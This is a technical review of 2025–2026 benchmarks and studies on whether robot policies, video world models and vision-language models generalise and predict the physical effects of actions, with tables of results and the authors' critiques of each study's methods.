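Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen considerably since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall score of 87.8% for its world action model, compared with 85.7% for π₀.₅. The model scored 96.2% with new starting poses, whereas no model in Fei and colleagues' benchmark had exceeded 46.2%, so unfamiliar starting poses are no longer a general weakness. The paper still lists new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene as unsolved. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another recent model, ABot-M0, which succeeded 96.75% of the time on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training.

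In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a simulator for studying such failures, with a robot arm at a table of blocks marked with letters and pictures. Researchers can vary the training demonstrations and then test the robot on tasks the demonstrations left out (Ai2, *ToyBlocks*). The simulator runs the physics separately from the graphics, so it can show one recorded movement under many lights and backgrounds (PyTorchKR, *ToyBlocks*, 2026). It can also vary physical conditions such as block size and table height.

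WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026) describes the first experiments. Ai2 trained three models, including π₀.₅, on blocks on the left side of the table and tested them on the right. It also trained them on stacks of two and five blocks and tested them on stacks of three and four. The models did badly on both tests, even though they had already been trained on large amounts of other data. The article gives no success rates. Ai2 improved the results but considers the problem far from solved. The stacking result is more surprising, because three and four lie between the trained heights and stacking works the same way at every height.

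ToyBlocks can also test planning and movement separately. ManiFlow-TB, a model that controls the arm, completed 54% to 59% of three-block tasks in simulation when given a correct plan, so it often failed even when it didn't need to plan. On a real arm, single skills such as picking up or turning over a block succeeded 81% of the time. With a second model choosing each step, the robot spelled the right word in 15 of 30 trials, all with the letters upright and visible.

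The training data have two gaps that matter for cause and effect. PyTorchKR reports that failed attempts were cut from the public demonstrations, so a policy can't learn from them how to recover. The program that generates the demonstrations can also use exact positions and orientations that a camera wouldn't show. For example, it can turn over the block with the needed letter on a hidden face without checking other blocks first. A robot that copies this won't learn to search and will have to guess which block to turn.

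### Learning a task from one demonstration

The best recent evidence that robots can generalise from demonstrations comes from companies with very large datasets. Generalist's GEN-1, from April 2026, was first trained on half a million hours of recordings of people, with no robot data. After further training on about an hour of robot data for each task, it succeeded 99% of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64% on these tasks, and a model trained from scratch averaged 19%.

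These figures measure reliability on practised tasks, while Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports results on new ones. The model keeps a recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its 30-second memory while it controls the robot, and its weights don't change. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average was 83%.

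When the researchers put two separate demonstrations in memory, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did both in order and added the movements in between. Zhou and colleagues' models had failed at this kind of combination in 2025. They could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but couldn't do both in sequence.

In September 2026 Skild AI released S1, which learns a task from a single video, also without changing its weights. Le Fil Robotique's *Skild AI utilise l'IA physique de NVIDIA pour apprendre de nouvelles tâches* (2026) reports the company's figures of 66% success per step on new multi-step tasks, compared with 9% for a system that Skild did not identify. It took 11 minutes to go from recording a demonstration of repotting a plant to the robot doing the task. If steps succeeded independently and the robot never retried, it would finish a ten-step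 task less than 2% of the time at a rate of 66% per step. The robot must therefore recover from many failed steps or do much better than 66% on the long tasks that Skild has shown.

### A banana instead of a brush

Generalist also fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of demonstrations in which people used a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. When the robot had a banana instead, it swept with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl. In another test, a sheet of paper covered the bowl, and the robot removed the paper first. The company gives only example videos of these variations, not success rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the robot failed.

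On a causal reading, the model has learned that a brush is useful for this job because it is stiff and can reach the block and push it. A banana can do the same, and a dustpan can do something better than pushing. Removing the paper also fits this reading, because a block can't go into a covered bowl.

The robot may be relying on similarity. The banana is long and easy to grip, so it could trigger the movement the robot learned for a brush, and the dustpan could trigger scooping, which people do with many tools. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found no close match, but it searched by verbal description, which could miss a similar movement with a spatula or a tray.

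Some of the model's other behaviour supports the similarity reading. When fine-tuned only to put one block into one bowl, it sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour, which the task didn't require. Generalist also found that the model improvised more after fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because it stayed closer to its broad original training. This suggests that the model draws on a large stock of habits, although a general understanding of tools could come from the same training. Reliance on habits may also help to explain the 2025 results on LIBERO, where the models had trained on many nearly identical scenes.

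A better test would include a tool that looks right but can't do the job. Suppose the friction coefficient between block and table is 0.4. A 50-gram block then takes about 0.2 newtons to push, and a 500-gram block about 2 newtons. The robot can choose between a brush made of soft foam, which folds at 1 newton, and a stiff book:

| Tool | Looks like the demonstrated brush? | Moves the light block? | Moves the heavy block? |
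|---|---|---|---|
| Soft foam brush | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stiff book | No | Yes | Yes |

A robot that chooses by appearance will pick the brush for both blocks. One that considers the forces will pick the book for the heavy block but has no reason to avoid the brush for the light one. The blocks should look the same, and the robot should lift each block and press each tool against the table before it chooses. The tester should separately check that the robot can tell soft tools from stiff ones and heavy blocks from light ones, since a robot that can't feel the difference would fail for a reason unrelated to causal reasoning.

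Only the first choice in each trial should count, because a robot that sees the brush fold can switch to the book without having predicted anything. If the tools change sides at random, a robot that chooses blindly has only about a 2% chance of picking the book in at least 15 of 20 trials with heavy blocks. The robot also shouldn't find out between trials whether its choice would have worked, or it could learn the answer by trial and error, as the dogs with the trap tube could.

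## Can video world models predict what an action will cause?

A robot choosing between a foam brush and a stiff book to push a heavy block could use a video world model to generate a video of each attempt, then pick the tool that works in its video. If the model shows the block sliding into place both times, the robot has no reason to prefer the book, however realistic the videos look.

A planner chooses an action by comparing the predicted results of its options, so an error shared by every option can do less harm than a smaller error that hides the difference between them. Suppose a heavy block moves with probability 0.2 after a gentle push and 0.6 after a hard one. If a model predicts 0.5 and 0.9, each prediction is off by 0.3, but a planner whose goal is to move the block will still choose the hard push. If the model instead predicts 0.4 for both, each prediction is off by only 0.2, but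 the planner has no basis for choosing between the pushes.

### Changing one detail in the prompt

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 319 pairs of prompts to test whether video world models can predict how a change in one physical detail affects the outcome. The prompts in each pair share a real image, taken from a car or beside a robot arm just before something happens, and differ in that one detail. In one pair, the car crawls forward in the first prompt and launches at full power in the second. The prompts don't give the outcome, so the model has to work out how far the car gets.

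Each pair changes one of six variables. Three belong to the surroundings: surface friction, the material or medium, and the arrangement of obstacles. The others belong to the action: where it is applied, how strong it is, and when its parts happen relative to other events. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, then answers yes-or-no questions about four criteria:

| Criterion | Check on one video | Check on the pair |
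|---|---|---|
| Adherence | The prompted action happens | The actions differ in the way the prompts do |
| Physics | Nothing teleports or changes shape without a cause | The videos match at first, then separate as physics predicts |
| Environment | The background and camera stay stable | Both videos have the same background |
| Outcome | – | The final states differ in the right direction |

The paired score is the average pass rate on the four paired checks. Cai and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026:

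| Model | Single-video average | Paired average | Correct paired outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
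| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

The paired average makes weak models look better than they are. A model that generated the same video twice would score 25%, because it would always pass the environment check and fail the other three. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%, only slightly more. The outcome column better indicates whether a planner could use the videos.

Accuracy also depended on the variable being tested. Outcomes were correct in 40.4% of cases for the strength of an action, 30.9% for its position and 23.9% for materials, but only about 15% for obstacles, timing and friction. Accuracy was lowest for object mass, at 7.4%. Mass is a hidden property here, since the image is the same whether the prompt describes the object as heavy or light.

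Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond best to changes with striking visible effects, such as a car accelerating hard. That would explain the low scores for mass and friction, but it doesn't explain why models did about as badly on obstacles as on friction, since a change of obstacles is also easy to see.

### How much the paired scores add

HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but only 12.2% of pairs. Much of this gap may come from failures to carry out the prompted action, which are visible without comparing the two videos. The model carried out the action in only 42.6% of single videos. If its successes were independent, both videos in a pair would show the right action about 18% of the time, and a pair is unlikely to diverge correctly if one of the actions never happens.

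Across the study, 314 pairs passed every check made on one video at a time. Of these, 13.1% (about 41 pairs) failed on paired physics and 8.3% failed on the outcome. Checking videos individually therefore catches most of the failures. The failures it misses are the most dangerous for a planner, because neither video looks wrong on its own.

Another limitation is that these models take words as input, so a model might handle ice correctly in general and still fail to connect the word "icy" with the road in the image. Each prompt also produces only one video, so two videos can differ by chance, as Khanbayov and Kurban showed using different random seeds.

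Gemini agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions in a sample of 421, and people agreed with each other on 84.0%. Gemini's scoring is therefore nearly as consistent as human scoring, but the 0.8-point gap between the top two models is weak evidence that one is better.

### Comparing predictions with real recordings

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) specifies actions with recorded movements instead of words. Its 335 episodes, 235 with robots and 100 with human hands, show picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. A world model receives the first image and the recorded movements, then generates a video to be compared with what really happened. People controlled the movements in 275 of the episodes, and about 40% of the attempts in those episodes failed. A trained policy controlled the robot in the other 60.

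The researchers tested seven models, five of them on robots. They scored how closely the predicted paths of the arm and the handled object matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first 30 seconds of the human-controlled episodes on one robot, the AgiBot G2, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored lower for the object than for the arm in every setting.

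Some gap is expected because the commands almost entirely determine how the arm moves, while the object's motion also depends on contact, weight and friction. A soft towel is also harder to match between videos than a rigid arm, which may lower the object scores a little.

A vision-language model scores outcomes by checking statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper" against the last frame of each attempt. In one generated video, the arm closely followed its real path, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open.

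The best model on the AgiBot robot, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 72.5 for outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole episodes of about two minutes. About 60% of attempts succeeded, so a model that always showed success would score at least about 60. Over whole episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 did no better than that, and the other four models scored between 33 and 42.

Errors also build up over long videos. Cosmos 3 Nano's overall score fell from 54.0 in the first 30 seconds to 26.6 over the full episode.

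GE-Sim 2.0 also had an advantage, because its underlying network had trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. On a different robot, YAM, its lead over the next-best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. The scoring seems sound, since 119 people who chose between pairs of generated videos agreed with the scores 88% to 93% of the time.

### Why a missed grasp turns into a success

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 recordings of a robot picking up a peach, and the gripper closes around the peach every time. The model could learn that the peach rises only when the gripper closes around it, or that it rises whenever the gripper closes nearby. Both rules fit all the recordings, but they predict different outcomes when the gripper closes three centimetres to the left of the peach.

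Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a general version of this. Suppose the recordings contain only one action for each situation x, written a = π(x). For any predictor f(x, a), there is then another that ignores the action:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

h and f make exactly the same predictions on the recordings, so training error can't show which is right. The driving policy that relied on the dashboard light had a similar problem.

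The proof shows that a network could ignore the action without any penalty, not that it will. Evidence on what networks actually do comes from Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, who altered successful movements so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They compared versions of a world model called DreamDojo before and after further training on successful demonstrations:

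| Model size | Training | Good movements shown completing the task | Bad movements shown failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Original | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| 2 billion parameters | Further successes | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | Original | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | Further successes | 92.0% | 12.8% |

The smaller model's results fit the explanation, since training on more successful examples made it worse at showing failures. But a model that rarely shows a task being completed will get some failures right by default, so part of the original 48.7% may reflect poor predictions in general. The larger model was already bad at showing failures, and further training didn't change that.

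### From the command to the object

A video world model's wrong prediction can begin with the robot's movement, with contact, or with the object's response. Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) test these stages separately in *WorldSimProbe*, using more than 18,000 cases from three robot simulators. They trained six open-source world models on each simulator's official data before testing them.

The models respond too weakly even to small changes in a movement. In one cube-stacking example, the simulated robot started to fail when the change reached 0.05. LingBot-VA showed lasting failure only from 0.374, and Cosmos-3-Nano only from 1.78, about 36 times the true threshold. For changes between the true threshold and a model's own, the model would show a planner a successful stack when the movement actually knocks the stack over or misses it.

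Unfamiliar movements cause further errors. When Co and colleagues replayed movements from one task in the scene of another, all six models followed a movement less accurately the less typical it was of the scene. The models were also 11 to 16 points less accurate with the awkward movements of policies early in training, which a planner most needs to reject, than with those of well-trained policies.

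To test contact, the researchers used movements that never properly engage an object, so the object should stay still. On average, it did so in

- 75.0% of cases when they had added extra objects to the scene;
- 54.5% when the arm passed close to the object;
- 38.6% when the scene looked like ordinary contact but they had removed the commands needed to produce it.

LingBot-VA, the model from Li and colleagues' *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, got 40.3% of the last group right. It had the best overall scores in two of the three simulators, so even a model that follows movements comparatively well can predict contact that wouldn't happen.

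The last test covers eight kinds of interaction, including pushing, pulling, shaking and knocking over. A vision-language model sorted the generated videos into these types and matched only 17.7% to 21.8% of them to the right type, depending on the world model. Random sorting would get 12.5% right. Tapping was the easiest, at 41% to 57%, while shaking was almost never right.

Co and colleagues measured the arm's motion directly because they found that a vision-language model judged it poorly. For unusual movements, the model rated the robot as following its commands in 91.7% of videos, compared with 42.2% for people. Such models may rely on whether a video looks normal, so benchmarks need to check their accuracy on failures and unusual movements as well as expert ones.

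### Using the videos

A generated video can serve as a plan if a robot can carry out the movements in it. *RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this. A model generates a video of a human hand or a robot arm doing a task, such as opening a drawer or folding a towel. Software recovers the movements from the video, and a simulated robot performs them in a reconstruction of the scene. The robot has to complete the task and every key step in it, such as the grasp and the lift.

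Success fell as tasks became longer and when objects were soft. Common faults were contact in the wrong place and objects that deformed impossibly. Further training on manipulation videos helped but didn't remove these faults. An earlier benchmark, WoW-World-Eval, tested predicted behaviour on real robots. Jiang and colleagues consider its range of tasks limited, and use simulation because real trials are expensive and hard to repeat.

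Like the tests of VITA, this test checks the arm movements in a video but not how objects respond in it. A correct video can also fail it if the software misreads the video. When Co and colleagues gave similar software correct videos, its error was 3.1 times as high for movements from early-stage policies as for expert ones, and 5.6 times as high for movements borrowed from other tasks.

Engineers would also like to use world models to test policies. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates what the cameras would see next, and the policy responds to those images. This could save a lot of time on real robots if success rates in the generated videos ranked policies in the same order as real trials do.

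*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, WMBench, built from 2,989 recordings of eight real tasks. People scored generated episodes from 0 to 3, in effect giving two points for the right outcome and one for a realistic video. The 324,000 "rollouts" reported in the paper are short segments. Each episode consists of 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes.

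Ma and colleagues compared these scores with automatic measures of video quality. The consistency of an object's appearance over time correlated with the human score at 0.88. Background stability correlated at −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. The researchers conclude that visual and geometric accuracy are the best signs of a useful model, but part of that relationship arises because the human score includes a point for realism.

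A more direct test of ranking comes from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*. They ran five policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, 50 times per task, and then ran the same policies inside seven world models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of success rates rose and fell together exactly:

| Source of the second set of results | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of the stages at which policies failed |
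|---|---|---|
| The same simulator, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05, the best world model on success rates | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

DW05 gives some information about which policy is better, but almost none about where each policy fails. An engineer who relied on DW05 could spend weeks improving a robot's grasp when the robot was failing at putting things down.

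Zhang and colleagues also ran a paired-intervention test, changing one feature of a scene at a time. Turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

Across 60 such changes, 95.2% of the models' predictions were too small. The researchers chose changes with large effects, which made underestimates more likely than overestimates, but that doesn't explain why the models so often got the direction wrong. The best model for each type of change was right about the direction for 68.5% of changes in position, 59.0% in orientation and 75.8% in size, while repeated runs of the simulator agreed at least 95% of the time.

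Most of these benchmarks use only images, which limits what they can test about weight or grip. WorldArena 2.0 also covers predictions of touch, though Duan and colleagues describe it as still mostly based on simulation.

Generated videos can also be used to train policies, and errors again appear mainly in unfamiliar conditions. Co and colleagues trained policies for one task on videos from three world models. With ordinary movements, the policies succeeded 78% to 86% of the time. With unfamiliar ones, success was 53% for the policy trained on Ctrl-World's videos, 34% for BWM's and 21% for Cosmos-3-Nano's. The models rank in the same order by accuracy on altered movements.

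### What improves the predictions

The way a network receives the robot's movements makes a large difference. Ma and colleagues compared several methods using the same small video model, Wan 2.1, and measured how closely the arm followed its real path:

| How the network receives the movement | Path accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.158 |
| As extra inputs that the network can attend to | 0.162 |
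| Through an added network that processes spatial maps | 0.257 |
| As a map aligned with the image and combined with it from the start | 0.353 |

A map shows where in the image the gripper will be, so the network doesn't have to work this out from a list of joint angles. GE-Sim 2.0 uses similar maps, which may help explain its results in WorldOracle. But knowing where the gripper goes isn't enough to predict what the object will do. Over full episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 73.5 for following paths and 60.3 for outcomes.

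The evidence for adding general video is weaker. Ma and colleagues report that internet and physics videos raised the average of seven quality measures to 0.614. The average rose only because of one measure, the stability of pixels over time, which their own analysis had found to be a misleading sign of a good model. The average of the other six fell from 0.619 to 0.612. Making the model larger doesn't solve the problem either, though the larger DreamDojo showed fewer failures than the smaller one.

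Adding failures to the training data is the obvious remedy for excessive optimism, but the choice of failures matters. The training data for the AgiBot robot in WorldOracle already included about 20% failed or poor attempts, and the models still made the errors described above. Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, creates failures that differ from a success in a known way:

1. It takes a successful demonstration and keeps the beginning unchanged.
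2. It alters the rest by varying amounts, for example by weakening the grip.
3. A simulated or real robot carries out each version to find out whether it works.
4. The world model trains further on the failures, the altered movements that still succeeded, and the original data.

The network now has examples of different actions from the same starting point, so a predictor that ignores the action no longer fits the data. Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures made this way and another on 140 ordinary policy failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first model rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failed ones, while the second rated them only 0.014 higher. The two sets also contained different kinds of failure, so the shared starting point may not be the only reason for the gap.

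With longer training, the results on one set of simulated tasks were as follows:

| Measure | Further training on ordinary data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failed actions rated above 0.5 | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Successful actions rated 0.5 or below | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Chance that a random success is rated above a random failure | 49.5% | 74.3% |

CureWM's 30.2% on the first measure was the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%. The last row is the most informative, because a model can improve on the first measure simply by rating everything lower. On a different set of longer tasks, CureWM rated only 2.5% of failed actions above 0.5, but it gave 99.4% of successful actions a failing score.

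CureWM also helped in a test with a real robot arm that moved a cup. By an automatic measure, 27 of 30 predicted videos of failed actions were closer to success after ordinary training, compared with 10 of 30 after CureWM. People who judged 15 of the CureWM videos saw no false successes, compared with 8 in the videos from the model before CureWM training.

These better predictions haven't yet made robots more successful. In the simulated tasks, average success was 96.6% with CureWM and 96.8% with ordinary further training, and using the predictions to choose among several candidate movements didn't clearly help. In another simulator, one version of the method reduced the number of trials in which the robot opened a drawer from 28 out of 30 to 17. The same network also chooses the robot's movements, and it had been learning to imitate the failed ones. When Xu and colleagues left the failed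 movements out of the training for choosing movements, the robot opened the drawer in 20 trials.

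## Can language and vision-language models answer causal questions about physical tasks?

A vision-language model can predict the effect of an action in words, without having to generate an accurate video of it. In the usual test, researchers show the model a scene or a short video and ask what will happen next, why something happened, or what would have happened if something had been different. The answers are easier to score than a generated video, and they don't depend on how well a robot can grip objects. But a model may be able to guess the answer from the wording of the question.

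### Colliding shapes

CLEVRER, which Kexin Yi and colleagues introduced in 2020, set the pattern for these tests. Its videos show simulated cubes, spheres and cylinders that slide across a plain surface and collide. It has four types of question:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | What colour is the object that enters last? |
| Explanatory | Which object is responsible for the second collision? |
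| Predictive | What will happen next? |
| Counterfactual | What would happen without the red cube? |

The researchers could find the right answers to the counterfactual questions by deleting an object, such as a red cube, and rerunning the simulation. Their system, which combined neural networks with a symbolic program, correctly answered about 88% of descriptive questions but only 42% of counterfactual ones.

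The scoring accounts for part of that gap. Each counterfactual question listed several possible outcomes, and the system had to judge all of them correctly to get the point. A system that judged each of four outcomes correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get the point only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. By 2021 a neural network called Aloe, which had no built-in physics simulator, had raised the counterfactual score to about 76%. Aloe trained on CLEVRER's own questions, so its score shows that a network can learn one small simulated world well, but doesn't show that it can answer questions about a real setting such as a kitchen.

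*CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) added questions about whether one object caused, enabled or prevented an event. Suppose a ball ends up in a bucket. If it was lying still and another ball knocked it in, the other ball caused this. If it was already rolling towards the bucket and another object lifted a gate out of its way, that object enabled it. In both cases the ball would have stayed out without the other object, so this counterfactual can't separate causing from enabling. The difference is whether the ball was already tending towards the bucket. The dataset's 58,000 questions were easy for people but difficult for the models of 2020.

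### Questions about real videos

*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to real videos. It has five types of question: descriptive, anticipation (what will happen next), hypothetical, counterfactual and planning. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), leading models did significantly worse than people, particularly on anticipation and hypothetical questions. To answer an anticipation question, a model only has to predict what follows from what it sees, without imagining any change to the scene. Poor results on these questions therefore suggest that models have trouble predicting events in general, in addition to any trouble they have with cause and effect.

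Nobody can rerun the events in a real video with one object removed, so the right answer to a counterfactual question about a real kitchen has to be what informed people agree would have happened. Their agreement is usually good enough for a dropped glass, but it is less reliable when the outcome depends on weight or friction.

Real scenes also make guessing easier. If somebody knocks a glass off a table and one of the options is "it breaks", a model can choose correctly without using the video. A tester can add a nearly identical video in which the glass lands on a cushion and ask the same question. A model that ignores the videos gives the same answer twice and gets one wrong, so it scores zero if both answers must be correct. A model that chooses randomly between two options scores 25% on average. This is a paired-intervention test in multiple-choice form. Krojer, Komeili and colleagues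 (2025) collected 55,000 multiple-choice examples for *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* because superficial cues in videos and questions can inflate scores.

A model may also fail because it misses the relevant events in a long video. In *CaST-Bench* (2026), the model has to find several clues at different times and places and connect them into a causal chain. Current models struggled, but including accurate causal chains in their reasoning improved their answers. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding and connecting the evidence.

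### Why open the lid before washing?

The most detailed recent test of this kind is Causal-Plan-Bench, from June 2026. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Token Predictors Are Not Planners*, built its 1,200 questions from first-person videos, mostly of kitchen and factory work:

1. An OpenAI model outlines the goal of a video and the steps towards it.
2. It finds where each step begins and ends, and drops steps that the video doesn't clearly show.
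3. For each step, it records what had to be true beforehand, what changed, what would happen if a condition failed, and how to recover.
4. It turns these records into two million candidate questions and answers.
5. Other models select the best 200 candidates for each of 12 tasks. Two experts check each one, and 100 per task remain.

Half of the questions are multiple choice and cover the preconditions and effects of actions. In one, a person places a mixing bowl on a kitchen scale, and the model has to say how the arrangement has changed. One wrong option has the bowl still beside the scale, and another has flour already in the bowl. The model has to choose the description that matches the right moment. If the clip shows the bowl on the scale, the model can do this by looking, without predicting anything.

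The other half are open questions about how steps depend on each other, what happens if a condition fails, and how to repair a bad plan. One video shows somebody taking the red lid off a container and later washing it. The model has to explain how the first step makes the second possible. A language model grades the answer against a rubric with four bands, shown here with invented answers:

| Score | What the answer contains | Example |
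|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1.00 | The effect, the condition it satisfies, and how they connect | Taking off the lid uncovers the mouth, so the sponge and water can reach the inside. |
| 0.50–0.75 | The right dependency, in less detail | With the lid off, the inside can be washed. |
| 0.25–0.50 | The right dependency, barely explained | It has to be open before it can be washed. |
| 0–0.25 | Only the order of events, or the wrong dependency | The person opens it and then washes it. |

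The third answer is correct but gets less than half the marks. A model could therefore identify every dependency and still average below 50, so low scores on the open questions partly reflect how fully a model explains its answers.

The multiple-choice scores are easier to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro got 38.33% right, and guessing would get 25%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the share it knew, k, satisfies

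k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.3833

which gives k ≈ 0.18. Its overall score was 38.18, while experts scored 86.97. The gap is too large to blame on the rubric.

### What does training on causal answers teach?

Lu and colleagues also used their method to produce a million training examples with written-out reasoning. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on these examples and called the result Causal Planner. Its score rose from 33.23 to 45.28, above every other model they tested, including GPT-6 Astra:

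| Model | Causal-Plan-Bench | Same questions without video | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Planner | 45.28 | 22.90 | 57.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.04 | – | 60.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 | 19.42 | 58.94 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.99 | 20.07 | 52.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.23 | – | 53.04 |

One version of the paper gives the score of 38.18 to Gemini 3 Pro, but a later version gives it to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the open questions, one version gives 36.15 to GPT-5.4 and the other gives it to GPT-5.6-sol. Different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so it is unclear which models earned these scores.

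Some evidence suggests that Causal Planner learned more than the format. Without the video, it answered only 26% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so it hadn't learned to spot the correct option from its wording. With the video, its score rose from 35.83% before training to 46.67% afterward, and longer explanations can't raise a multiple-choice score.

The same OpenAI model helped to write the training data, reward answers during training and grade the open questions, so its grades might be biased towards answers that resemble its own. To check for this, Lu and colleagues had two models from other companies grade the same answers, and both still ranked Causal Planner first. Three experts also rated each of 900 answers. The automatic grades had a correlation of 0.835 with the experts' ratings but were 3 points higher on average.

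Other results suggest that familiarity with the format helped. Causal Planner led Gemini on the open questions by 5.9 points with the video and 3.0 points without it. The lead without the video can't come from understanding what happens in it, but could come from general knowledge of how such tasks go or from knowing how detailed an answer must be to score well.

Training also raised scores less on three other benchmarks, by an average of 4.3 points compared with 12 on Causal-Plan-Bench. Causal Planner ranked first on Causal-Plan-Bench but fourth across the other three. The scales differ, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but a general improvement in causal understanding should have preserved more of Causal Planner's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

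Causal Planner probably learned some causal reasoning and some of the answer format. To separate the two, researchers could train a second copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on a million examples of the same length and style that describe the same videos without explaining causes. If that copy also scored in the low forties, most of the gain would come from the format. Researchers could also test both models on short questions in an unfamiliar style, such as which of two objects to move first.

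### Marking the explanation as well as the answer

A right answer can rest on wrong reasoning, and one remedy is to grade the reasoning separately. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, supply an expert-drawn causal graph with each of 3,062 questions about images and videos. The model explains its reasoning and gives an answer, and a language model checks the explanation against the graph. One of the measures is the share of the graph's arrows that the explanation mentions:

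relation awareness = arrows correctly described ÷ arrows in the graph

For the container, the graph might have one arrow from removing the lid to an uncovered mouth and another from the uncovered mouth to water reaching the inside. An explanation that includes only the second arrow scores 0.5.

This measure can expose a lucky guess, but a model can write a good explanation that played no part in its choice. To test whether the explanation affects the answer, a tester could change one step, have the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

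Tang and colleagues sort their questions by Pearl's three levels and place those about reaching a goal at the counterfactual level. But choosing an action to reach a goal normally requires knowing only the effects of interventions, as when the robot chooses its next push. A good score on these questions therefore wouldn't show that a model can work out what would have happened in a particular past case.

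### Putting a chore in order

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ENACT*, avoid free-text grading by having models put images or changes in order. They took recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities and picked out moments when something changed, such as a hand closing around a drill. In one task, the model gets the starting image and a list of changes in the right order, and has to sort the later images to match. In the other, the images are in order and the model has to sort the changes. A program accepts any order consistent with the evidence, since some activities allow more than one.

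The table shows the share of neighbouring steps that people and models from 2025 got right. Each sequence includes the starting image, so a three-image sequence has two images to sort.

| | Sorting images, 3 in sequence | Sorting images, 10 in sequence | Sorting changes, 3 in sequence | Sorting changes, 10 in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 46.9% | 86.3% | 55.3% |
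| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 37.0% | 87.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.7% | 20.2% | 73.3% | 28.5% |

Some drop in accuracy is expected as sequences get longer, because two images have only two possible orders and nine have 362,880. People's accuracy didn't drop, which suggests that they follow the state of the room from step to step and so rule out most orders at once. Many of the models got almost none of the long sequences entirely right.

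Every model in the table did better at sorting changes than at sorting images. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are better at reasoning backwards in text than at imagining what comes next. A simpler explanation is that the list of changes itself contains clues to the order. The robot can't let go of a drill before grasping it, so a model can work out part of the order without the images. Removing the images, as Lu and colleagues did with their videos, would show how much of the advantage comes from such clues.

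Both tasks also give the model the outcomes, so it can match "the toolbox is now open" to the image of an open toolbox without being able to predict that pulling the lid would open it. ENACT tests whether a model can recognise and keep track of the effects of actions, which an agent needs to do, but it does not require the model to predict an effect it hasn't seen.

### Working out that a tool is needed

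In *OmniEAR*, a 2025 benchmark, language models act in environments described entirely in text. Its 1,500 household and industrial scenarios include continuous physical properties such as weight. Some tasks are direct commands. In others, the agent has to work out from the physical situation that it needs a tool or another agent's help, for example by comparing a cabinet's weight with what one robot can lift.

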